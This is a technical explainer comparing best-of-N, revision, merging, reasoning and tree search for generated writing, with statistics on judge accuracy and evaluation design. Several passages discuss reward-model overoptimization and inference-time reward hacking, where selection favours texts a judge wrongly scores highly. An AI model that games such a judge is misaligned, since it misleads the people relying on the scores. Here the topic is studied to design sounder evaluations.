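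## Simpler ways to spend the same computation

The two-stage procedure was estimated earlier to generate about 4,850 tokens for a four-paragraph passage. Several simpler methods could use the same number of tokens. The table compares their token counts, assuming 100 tokens for a plan, 430 for a draft and 220 for a ballot or a set of comments.

| Method | How it works | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
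| One answer | A plan and a draft in one reply | 530 |
| One revision | A planned draft, comments on it, and a rewritten draft | 1,180 |
| Merging | Five planned drafts and one reply that combines them | 3,080 |
| Best-of-5 | Five planned drafts and five ballots | 3,750 |
| Two-stage procedure | Five plans, five ballots, five drafts from the winner, five ballots | 4,850 |
| Reasoning model | Private reasoning and one draft | 430 plus the reasoning, often thousands |

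Few published comparisons count all of these costs. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), most studies leave the judge's work out of the budget and measure cost in samples, tokens or arithmetic operations instead of money. Methods that rely heavily on judging can therefore look cheaper than they are.

### Choosing, revising and searching on the same questions

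*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of using a judge on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 questions in each subject. The judge was a larger model, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B. Each question had its own rubric, with weights for things a good answer should contain or avoid. GPT-OSS-120B independently graded the final answers against that rubric.

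**Best-of-N.** The small model wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 complete answers. The judge scored each one separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and the program kept the answer with the highest score. The chosen answer beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of writer, judge, subject and N. The mean gain rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with forty. The average quality of the answers hardly changed with N, so the gain came from choosing among them.

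Writing ten times as many answers made the gain about 2.2 times as large. The expected-maximum formula predicts a factor of 2.1, so these answers behaved much like independent draws from a normal distribution.

**Revision.** The judge read the answer and the rubric, then picked one to three general faults from a list of eight, such as unsupported claims or a missing part of the answer. In a second call, without the rubric, the judge turned these faults into specific comments, and the small model rewrote its answer once. The average score rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Comments from Qwen3-30B helped more than those from GPT-OSS-20B every time.

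The judge models had 2.5 to 20 times as many parameters as the writer models, so their comments could supply facts that the writer models lacked. A model commenting on its own toast doesn't have this larger model to draw on.

**Beam search** is the closest of the three methods to Tree-of-Thoughts. The small model extended its answer one line at a time, and the judge estimated how likely each partial answer was to become a good one. The program kept only the few with the highest estimates. In the table, the first score in each pair is with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and the second is with Qwen3-30B.

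| Writer and subject | Single answer | Keep 1 of 4 | Keep 2 of 8 | Keep 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 37.6 / 41.5 | 40.2 / 44.7 | 46.3 / 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 30.7 / 38.1 | 36.4 / 46.4 | 44.9 / 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 40.5 / 45.7 | 45.4 / 49.1 | 51.0 / 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 46.4 / 53.0 | 55.6 / 61.9 | 60.4 / 66.0 |

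A larger budget helped in every row, but on science questions Llama's score stayed below its single-answer score. Picking partial answers at random should do about as well as writing one answer, so part of the search was lowering the score. The judge may have tended to pick openings that led to worse answers, or the search's 30-step limit may have cut some answers short.

The best-of-N results are encouraging, but gains in ordinary writing are likely to be smaller. The judge chose answers using the evaluator's marking scheme, and a task such as writing a toast to a librarian has no such scheme. The answers also came from small models with plenty of room to improve, and the questions mostly tested knowledge.

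The beam search results are less informative about voting on plans, because a plan usually includes the ending but lacks the finished sentences found in a partial answer, which has no ending yet. The study also did not give the three methods equal computation, so it cannot show whether one revision is a better use of computation than four answers.

### How the judge should give its verdict

Zhang and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions. They trained small models using the judge's verdicts under each version as rewards, then compared the models' answers.

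In 10 of 16 comparisons, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 led to better results than marking it true or false. The scores were not consistently more accurate, but they produced fewer ties, which gave the training more information. Ties are also a problem when choosing between drafts, so a rubric for drafts should probably use a scale instead of pass or fail.

Checking all the criteria in one call used less computation than making a separate call for each, but it gave better results in only 6 of the 16 comparisons. It also lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in roughly the first half of the list.

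The third comparison tested whether the judge should explain its verdict, and when. Giving the verdict before the explanation worked best in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was largest with the weakest judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken explanation can cause a weak judge to reach the wrong verdict. But an explanation written after the verdict can't change it, so the advantage over giving no explanation probably comes from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

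This result and a similar one from Fein and colleagues strengthen the case for testing ballots without an analysis. The evidence is indirect because this study measured accuracy against the majority judgment of three stronger models, not against human readers.

### When revision fits

Best-of-N can only return a text that the model already writes some of the time. If a model produces a usable draft with probability p, the chance of at least one in N independent attempts is

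1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 20%, five attempts include a usable draft 67% of the time. With p = 1%, they do so 5% of the time, and the program needs 69 attempts for an even chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) attributes the leveling off of repeated sampling to this. Once the easy problems are solved, each further success often takes exponentially more computation, so the extra computation has to go into individual answers.

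Revising makes sense when all the drafts share a fault. If all five toasts thank the librarian for her "unwavering dedication", a single instruction can remove the phrase, which would remain in whichever toast was chosen.

The evidence on revision is mixed. In the 2023 writing experiment, it brought direct passages up to the level of two-stage ones. Song also cites a 2019 system that planned, wrote and revised stories, with quality gains of 10% to 50% in user studies. But *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that two revision methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, performed worse than repeated sampling using the same number of tokens in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

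The difference may arise because a model often cannot find its own mistake in a calculation but can find a repeated word or a missing anecdote when it rereads its text. A rewrite can still make a good sentence duller, so the program should keep the original and let a person or a judge compare the two versions.

Revision also combines well with choosing among drafts. A program could write three planned drafts, use one ballot to pick the best, and give the writer the judge's analysis of that draft as comments. This takes about 2,240 tokens, less than half as many as the two-stage procedure, although no study here tested this exact combination.

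### Merging several drafts

Voting discards the losing drafts, including their best sentences. Merging instead has a model write a new text from all the drafts. *LLM-Blender* (2023), an early version, ranked candidates by comparing them in pairs, then used a specially trained model to combine the top few.

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, did the same with an ordinary prompt and no special training. In one test, Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, wrote five answers to each of a set of difficult, open-ended requests in 11 languages, then merged each group of five into one answer itself. GPT-4o compared the results with answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nine of the 11 languages, merging won more of these comparisons than best-of-5, which used a trained reward model to choose one answer.

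Merging was most useful with few drafts. Merging two raised the win rate by six percentage points, while best-of-N needed four for a similar gain. Neither method improved much beyond seven drafts. The size of the merging model also mattered. A 4-billion-parameter model was better at judging drafts than at merging them, and increasing the model from 27 billion to 111 billion parameters raised the win rate for merging by another 5.5 points.

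Variety among the drafts may matter even more. In a separate test on generating training data, Khairi and colleagues compared merging with best-of-N for two kinds of pool:

| Five candidates from | Merging, win rate | Best-of-5, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five different models | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| One model, DeepSeek-V3 | 59.0% | 58.9% |

Merging five answers from DeepSeek alone had no real advantage. The main part of that test used a low temperature of 0.3, and if the DeepSeek answers also came from that setting, they were probably very similar. Merging did help with answers from Command A, which also came from a single model but at a temperature of 0.7. Drafts from one plan probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

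Khairi and colleagues matched word sequences and found that a large proportion of the merged output came directly from the candidates. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites another study in which merging often amounted to copying one candidate, and reports that choosing a candidate can work as well as merging.

A model also judged the open-ended results, and a judge that scores thorough answers higher would naturally favor a text assembled from five others. Thoroughness is a fair standard for an answer about pensions, but a toast needs a single central idea. Merging the overdue-book speech with the one made of pupils' remarks could easily produce a longer toast that is worse than either. Merging makes more sense when the drafts share a plan, and one has the best opening while another tells the anecdote better.

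The prompt should prevent two common faults. The merging prompts in *Thomson* (2026) tell the model to respond as if directly to the request, because it otherwise tends to write about "combining the best of both responses". They also tell it to ignore the candidates' own formatting. Khairi and colleagues found it important to say that the model should drop the worst parts as well as keep the best. For the toast, a prompt might read:

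> Below are a request and five drafts of the same toast, in random order. Use the strongest draft as the base. Replace a passage only where another draft handles it better, and cut anything weak. Keep one central idea and stay under 280 words. Write only the finished toast, and do not mention the drafts.

Merging takes one 430-token reply, while five ballots take 1,100 tokens. It is therefore slightly cheaper than voting, provided that someone reads the result.

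### A model that reasons before it writes

Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before answering, usually with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable solutions. Such a model could in principle carry out the whole two-stage procedure within its reasoning, by thinking of several plans, rejecting most of them and then writing.

So far, the measured benefit of reasoning for prose is small. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three open models. Reasoning raised scores by 0.3% to 1.2% on two writing tests and by 7% to 11% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems. On the harder AIME 25 competition problems, scores roughly doubled or more.

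To find out why, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet label the steps in the models' reasoning. On mathematics, the models often checked their answers and backtracked from mistakes. On writing tasks, they mostly set subgoals and rarely did either. A reasoning model therefore already does much of the planning that the first stage of Tree-of-Thoughts adds.

Liu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of drafts being criticized and rewritten. Its score on one of the writing tests rose from about 72 to 84, close to GPT-5's 86. Language-model judges supplied the rewards during training, so some of the gain may reflect the judges' preferences.

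*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports less clear-cut results from human readers. Seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written each one. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
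|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

None of the readers' preferences clearly differed from an even split. Two readers agreed on the better story only 52% of the time, so they had no common preference for a judge to match. The judge was a set of models that the researchers had tuned to agree with human ratings of older stories, yet it chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. A program that used this judge to choose between the two kinds of model would almost always pick the reasoning model.

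The two GPT models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. The DeepSeek models are a better test because they share a common base, although their later training also differs in more than reasoning.

Reasoning can also use more computation than the method it replaces. On the automatic setting, GPT-5 generated an average of 7,846 reasoning tokens per story, more than a two-stage run uses to write four paragraphs. The high setting used 11,606, but readers' support rose by 2.9 percentage points, far too little for a study of that size to distinguish from chance.

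Instructions to reason make little difference either. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) had ten models fill gaps in narratives. Chain-of-thought instructions raised the average quality score from 3.80 to 3.82. Asking for counterfactual reasoning (how things might have gone otherwise) lowered it to 3.64.

Reasoning does not reliably make a model's texts more varied, so sampling several drafts is still useful. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that with reasoning turned on, one model's stories became more alike and another's less alike. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that generating several answers without reasoning worked better than spending the same number of tokens on answers with reasoning. The advantage grew with the number of answers, but the models were small and the tasks included mathematics,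 coding and theorem proving, not prose.

Newer models may gain less from extra attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided a fixed budget among separate attempts on five tests, including HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers to health questions. The benefit was smaller for more recent models on all five. The measure counts a success if any attempt succeeds, which assumes a perfect judge to pick that attempt, so the real benefit would be smaller.

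For a short text, the sensible first step is to generate one answer with the best model available, using moderate reasoning. If the result is good enough, the other methods are unnecessary.

### Tree search on a fixed budget

A full tree search can return to earlier branches, but that may not be a good use of a limited number of tokens. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave several methods the same 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. These are their average accuracies on the hardest problems in MATH 500:

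| Model | Repeated sampling | Ordinary tree search | Budget-aware tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |

Ordinary tree search lost to writing complete solutions and choosing one. It often opened new branches late, when too few tokens remained to finish them. The budget-aware version tracks the remaining share of the budget,

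ρ = 1 − C/B

where C is the number of tokens used so far and B is now the total budget. It multiplies the bonus for exploring by ρ, so the search starts broadly and then concentrates on finishing its best branches.

On a physics test, even ordinary tree search did much better than repeated sampling. But the researchers had no suitable judge for partial physics solutions, so they scored each one by how often it led to the known correct answer, and a writer has no known correct answer to use this way. Miyamoto and colleagues also did not count the judge's computation in the budget.

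*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and Rafique, 2026) tested two other tree searches with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One merged similar branches so aggressively that it ran out of places to search, so a larger budget could not help. The two-stage procedure has the same limitation after it drops four of its five plans, because any leftover tokens can only be used to write more drafts from the remaining plan.

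*Sample More, Reflect Less* describes an earlier study that compared seven methods, including Tree-of-Thoughts. With a cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, self-consistency beat the others while using much less of the budget. Self-consistency does not suit prose, but the result is further evidence that a more elaborate search is not necessarily better.

Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that search usually brings only marginal gains in open-ended text with no checkable answer. When the judge's scores are only weakly related to quality, more search can make the result worse, because it finds texts that the judge mistakenly scores highly. They recommend simpler methods such as re-ranking in these cases. They also report that using 20% to 30% of the computation for evaluation works well across studies. In the four-paragraph example, ballots account for 45% of the generated tokens.

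### One vote or two

A small mathematical model illustrates when a separate vote on plans is worthwhile. Its assumptions are invented, and it is not an experimental result.

As before, suppose that the quality of a text is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, the plan and the writing, and that each accounts for half of the variance. Suppose also that five plans take as much computation as one draft, and that voting takes none. Five plans and five drafts then take the same computation as six complete texts, each with its own independent plan that adds no computation.

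Let r_plan be the correlation between the plan vote and the true quality of the plans, and r_draft the same for the draft vote. Assume that r_draft is the same whether or not the drafts share a plan. The expected gains, in standard deviations of text quality, are

two stages: 1.163 × √0.5 × (r_plan + r_draft) = 0.822 × (r_plan + r_draft)

best-of-6: 1.267 × r_draft

The numbers 1.163 and 1.267 are the expected maximums of five and six standard normal draws. Two stages win if

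r_plan > (1.267 − 0.822) / 0.822 × r_draft ≈ 0.54 × r_draft

So for two stages to beat best-of-6, the plan vote has to be a little more than half as good as the draft vote. If a judge orders 73% of pairs of drafts correctly (r_draft = 0.66), best-of-6 gains 0.84 standard deviations. Two stages gain 1.09 if the judge is equally good at judging plans. If it orders only 60% of pairs of plans correctly, they gain 0.80, slightly less than best-of-6.

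Two of the assumptions favor the two-stage procedure. Drafts that share a plan are closer in quality, so a judge that makes errors of a fixed size will be less accurate on them. With the same judge, this raises the threshold from 0.54 to 0.74. Voting also uses tokens. In the four-paragraph example, 4,850 tokens would be enough for seven planned drafts and one round of five ballots, which raises the original threshold to 0.64.

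Longer texts favor the two-stage procedure, because a plan takes less computation relative to a draft. For the 1,500-word article, the same total budget covers only five complete texts and one round of ballots, and the threshold falls to 0.41. Because r_plan has not been measured, nobody knows whether current judges are above or below these thresholds.

A compromise for short texts is to request five different plans in one reply, write one draft from each, and vote once on the drafts. This uses about 3,750 tokens, and the vote is on finished drafts, so the judge doesn't have to predict how a plan will turn out. For a long article, it may be better to vote only on the plans and write one draft from the winner, which uses about 4,100 tokens instead of 13,200. If a person chooses the plan, no votes are needed and the total falls to about 3,000.

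## Testing whether the chosen text is better

The winning draft's score is weak evidence that voting improved the text, because that score is the reason the draft won. Suppose one of five toasts includes an anecdote that would embarrass the librarian, and the judge mistakes it for a warm personal detail. The mistake raises the toast's rating and its chance of winning. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one has a fault the judge misses.

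Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a simple model to separate real quality from lucky errors. The judge's rating is X + Z, where X is the true quality of a draft and Z is an independent error, both normally distributed. On average, the share of the winner's lead that reflects quality is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The share of the winner's rating lead that reflects real quality equals r², the square of the correlation between rating and quality. If a judge orders 73% of pairs correctly, r² is 0.44, so slightly more than half of the lead is error. At 60%, r² is only 0.10. With five drafts and a judge at 60%, the winner would lead by about 3.8 standard deviations of quality in the ratings, but the real gain would be 0.36.

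### How far selection can move the output

Choosing among N texts changes how likely each text is, but it can't produce one that the model would never have written. Imagine ranking every possible text from 0 (the judge's least favorite) to 1. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of N has density N·uᴺ⁻¹ at rank u. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

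D = log N − (N − 1)/N

with a natural logarithm. Researchers often treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The true figure is lower when the same output can come up repeatedly. For long texts that rarely repeat, the formula is close.

They also proved a version for text chosen block by block, which adds together the bounds for each block. If the plan and the draft are treated as two blocks, each chosen by a vote among five, the total is at most 1.62, about the same as for choosing among 12 or 13 complete texts.

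The divergence D in turn limits the gain in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no selection method can raise average quality by more than σ√(2D).

| Selection | Largest D | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ |
| Best of 5 | 0.81 | 1.27σ |
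| Two votes among 5 | 1.62 | 1.80σ |
| Best of 40 | 2.71 | 2.33σ |

The same limit applies to losses. Even a judge that always picked the worst of five drafts would lower quality by only about 1.2σ, so the main risk with five candidates is wasting compute on votes that don't improve the text.

### What happens with more candidates

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of overoptimization, the point at which further selection by an imperfect judge makes the real result worse. Human ratings were too expensive at that scale, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller judges on its verdicts, had each one pick the best of N answers, and checked the large model's score for the winner. As N grew, that score rose, peaked and then fell. The curve was

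R = d(α − βd), with d = √D

where R is the gain and α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000.

Random errors like those in the first model cannot cause such a fall, because in that model a higher rating always means higher expected quality. The fall happens only if the judge fails in a new way on unusual texts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge that was trained on answers where longer was always better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

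*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, though the peak may come too late to matter for five toasts. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 setup with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons for training the judges. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, D), where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond a certain point, extra candidates don't help unless the judge is also trained on more comparisons.

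Experiments on selection without training have produced different results on how soon that point comes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. Unit tests, which the judge never saw, showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge approved 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the tests. When the judge chose from 16, it approved 88% of its choices, but 29% passed.

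In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-N gains on medical and scientific questions were still growing at 40 answers. The most obvious difference is that their judges had a marking scheme for each question, while Zhou's judge had only the problem and the program. A judge of toasts is closer to Zhou's judge.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, explains why a judge can look better in a benchmark than it is at choosing. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot requests, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that agreement was about which requests had good answers in general. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27. Landesberg measured the benefit of selection as

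recovery = (chosen − random) / (best − random)

where each term is an average quality. The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain. Five other judges, on a smaller sample, ranged from 19% to 69%. In a pilot with 24 requests where one model wrote all four answers, as in the two-stage procedure, recovery was 2.2%. That pilot is tiny and used another model's scores as the reference, but it is a good reason to test a judge on drafts from a single writer.

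Researchers have tried to make selection less vulnerable to the judge's errors. Soft best-of-N chooses randomly among the high scorers, favoring higher scores, so one overrated candidate doesn't always win. In a study of robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it gave only a modest benefit with 75 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several judges reduces the problem without removing it, and instead proposes more pessimistic scoring. Zhou had the judge write its own solution before assessing the candidates, which helped larger judges and hurt the smallest. A judge can't write down a correct answer for a toast, but it could commit to a list of criteria before reading the drafts.

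### A test to run

The most useful test compares finished texts from the two-stage procedure with texts from a simpler method that uses the same amount of computation. For four short paragraphs, that method is best-of-7. Comparing the procedure with a single draft would only show that using nine times as much computation helps.

Two further versions test which vote is worth the extra computation. One replaces the plan vote with a random choice, and the other does the same for the draft vote. In normal use, a step with a random choice would need only one candidate, so the last column counts only one for that step.

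| Version | Plan | Draft | Tokens in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | Vote among 5 | Vote among 5 | 4,850 |
| Random plan | Random | Vote among 5 | 3,350 |
| Random draft | Vote among 5 | Random | 2,030 |
| Best-of-7 | One per draft | Vote among 7 | 4,810 |

If readers like the random-plan texts as much as the chosen ones, the plan vote wastes about 30% of the tokens. If they like the random-draft texts as much as the chosen ones, one draft from the winning plan is enough, which saves 58% of the tokens.

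Each reader sees the original request and two texts, but not the plans or which method produced each text. The program randomizes the order and removes formatting that could reveal the source. The reader picks the better text or calls a tie. The readers should resemble the intended audience and should not have built the system. In the 2023 study, the readers were people who had built it. Researchers need to fix the number of pairs and the main comparison in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false positive more likely.

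Several people should share the reading. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of retold stories, found that one annotator's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.40 with the median of two others. When reading time is limited, it is usually better to have one reader for each of many requests than three readers for each of a few.

Using a model as the evaluator is cheaper, but the model can make the same errors as the judge, as the models on a panel do. In Zhou's experiments, judges from different families accepted the same wrong programs 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. An evaluator's accuracy can also depend on the kind of text. Xia and colleagues checked one automatic evaluator against their story preferences, and it was 94% accurate when comparing machine-written stories with each other but 54% when comparing them with human-written ones.

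An evaluator's mistakes also hide real differences. If readers prefer one method 60% of the time and the evaluator matches their choice 73% of the time, it will prefer that method only 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 54.6% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, measuring the evaluator's errors on it, and correcting the result. If the evaluator is right with probability a whichever method produced the better text, the correction is

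true preference = (observed preference + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

The labeled sample has to come from the same comparison. Selection favors drafts whose faults a judge misses, so an evaluator that misses similar faults will be less accurate on the selected drafts than on ordinary ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a small uncorrected bias can produce a false winner.

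### How many pairs it takes

Suppose readers with a preference choose the two-stage text with probability p. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the number of decided pairs must be about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For a 60-40 preference, the top line is (0.98 + 0.41)² = 1.94 and the bottom is 0.01, which gives 194 pairs.

| True preference | Decided pairs needed |
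|---|---|
| 70-30 | 47 |
| 65-35 | 85 |
| 60-40 | 194 |
| 55-45 | 783 |
| 54-46 | 1,224 |

The last row uses the preference estimated earlier for the best of 64 stories over an average one. The formula is an approximation, and the exact sign test needs about 210 pairs for the 60-40 case. Higher statistical power also requires more pairs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, calculated that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes about 114 observations instead of 85.

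The 2023 study had 62 decided pairs, which split 41 to 21. With so few pairs, a real 60-40 preference would reach significance only about 28% of the time. The smallest significant split is 40 to 22, or 65%, so a significant result would overstate that preference. The reported split is just above this minimum, so the true preference could well be smaller than reported.

Human evaluations of generated text normally used small samples. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) gives their median size as 100 items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 experiments with human ratings from a 2019 conference. Only 24% reported a significance test, and only one paper had calculated its sample size in advance.

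Ties increase the number of requests needed. If readers call 38% of pairs a tie, as they did in 2023, reaching 194 decided pairs takes about 313 requests. The random-choice versions need about 390, because one time in five the random choice is the winner and both versions return the same text. The report should give the ties as well as the split, because a 60-40 preference among decided pairs, with 38% ties, means readers preferred the two-stage text in only 37% of all pairs.

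At the token prices assumed earlier, generating all four versions for 390 requests costs roughly $120, plus the charge for prompts. Reading costs far more, because each comparison takes about 16 hours at three minutes per pair. It therefore makes sense to compare the full procedure with best-of-7 first, and to test the separate votes only if the full procedure wins.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. If 194 decided pairs split evenly, the 95% confidence interval is 43% to 57%. A 60-40 preference is therefore unlikely, but a 55-45 preference remains plausible and might still justify using the method for an important speech.

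### Symptoms and checks

Some faults show up in the program's logs before anyone recruits readers.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores rise with more candidates, but readers see no difference | The judge is selecting its own errors, or the drafts are equally good | Show readers the winner and a random draft from the same set |
| Drafts ignore the winning plan | The plan is missing from the draft prompt, or is too vague to follow | Read the exact prompt, then have someone match shuffled drafts to plans |
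| Outputs grow longer | The judge favors length | Compare the word counts of winners and losers, then set a length limit |
| Outputs grow alike across requests | The judge favors typical prose, or the writer repeats itself | Compare the similarity of winners with that of randomly chosen drafts |
| The first candidate wins far more than a fifth of votes | Position bias, or code that gives it ties and unreadable ballots | Rotate the order and count unreadable ballots |
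| A model evaluator reports a large gain that readers don't see | The evaluator shares the judge's blind spots | Measure its accuracy on pairs that readers have labeled |

When outputs become more alike, changing the judge may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training reliably made their writing more predictable but barely changed how much they preferred predictable writing when judging. If randomly chosen drafts are as repetitive as the winners, the remedy is to change the plan prompt or add a second writing model.

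## Imitation, persuasion and detectors of machine-written text

Voting on drafts moves the text toward the criterion used in the vote. In the 2023 experiment, the vote was for the most promising passage. A head teacher giving the librarian's toast might prefer the draft that sounds most like her own speeches, and a campaigner trying to save the school library might want the letter most likely to change a councillor's mind. Researchers have tested selection for both purposes, but they know much less about how it affects detectors of machine-written text.

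### Imitating one speaker

Chen and Moscholios (2024), in *Using Prompts to Guide Large Language Models*, used the two-stage procedure to make Llama 3 talk like Elon Musk. They took the transcript of a long interview and changed Musk's name to "Mark2" so that the model would rely less on information about him from its training. The part they gave the model was 13,000 words, too long for Llama 3 to process at once, so they split it into five overlapping segments. For each segment, the model wrote a ten-paragraph conversation between two new speakers in Musk's style.

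The study compared three ways of prompting. The standard prompt described the task, and the chain-of-thought prompt added three steps to follow. In the two-stage tree-of-thoughts version, the model proposed three plans for imitating the style, voted five times to choose one, wrote three conversations from the winning plan, and voted five more times to choose the conversation closest to Musk's style. This took 16 replies per segment, while the other prompts took one each.

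Three raters who had studied or worked with English compared the results with a part of the interview the model had not seen. They scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for word choice, sentence structure, figurative language and sentence arrangement. Claude 3.5 also rated the similarity from 1 to 10, and a classifier labeled each paragraph as Musk's or not.

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought | Two-stage procedure |
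|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, out of 20 | below 11.80 | below 11.80 | 12.80 |
| Claude 3.5's ratings, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.80 | 6.10 |
| Paragraphs accepted as Musk's | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The two-stage procedure did better on all three measures, by a wider margin than expected from the 2023 writing experiment. One likely reason is that the final vote was based on the same quality that the raters and the classifier later measured.

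The experiment was small, however, with only five conversations per prompt, one for each segment. Even if the two-stage conversation had been better in all five segments, a sweep in either direction would happen by chance one time in 16. The classifier judged 50 paragraphs per prompt and accepted 15, 6 and 4 of them. If all the paragraphs were independent, a gap as wide as 15 to 6 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, but the ten paragraphs from each conversation are not independent.

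The classifier was also a limited test. It was trained to tell Musk from four other speakers, using 100 paragraphs by each of the five, and was right 93% of the time on paragraphs held back from training. With those proportions, always answering "not Musk" would be right 80% of the time. The classifier did not test for machine writing, so a paragraph could pass as Musk's and still look machine-written to a detector.

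In an earlier round of the same study, Llama 3 imitated Musk from a different interview, using a single standard prompt and no voting. Human raters gave those conversations a score of 13.30, and a classifier accepted 51% of their paragraphs. Both figures are higher than the two-stage ones. The results are not directly comparable because the task, test material and classifier all differed, but the choice of sample text may matter at least as much as the procedure.

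Chen and Moscholios did not test voting among three conversations written with the standard prompt, so their results cannot show whether the plans helped. They also built a chatbot that chooses one of three descriptions of Musk's style before the chat begins, then writes three replies to each message and shows the user the one that sounds most like him. They published no evaluation of it, only an excerpt in which it says "you know" and "I mean", the kind of verbal habit that is probably the easiest part of anyone's style to copy.

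### Newer models and ordinary writers

Most people have left behind far less text than Musk. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models from around the end of 2025 on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. The models wrote one review per prompt, with no voting.

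The researchers measured imitation by turning each text into an embedding designed to capture an author's style. The embeddings of two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, compared with 0.37 for reviews by different people. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.26 of the person's real reviews.

| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
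| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the examples. When the reviewers' own reviews were split in half, only 58 sentences in one half also appeared in the other. Gemini also reused one reviewer's complaint that "convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", replacing "fitbit" with "the developers". The second prompt explicitly prohibited copying, but Gemini still produced 690 exact matches.

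Voting for the draft closest to a sample would reward this kind of copying, and the head teacher might end up repeating last year's jokes to the same audience. Someone who wants drafts in their own style should therefore use ordinary code to remove any that reuse whole sentences from the samples before the judge sees them.

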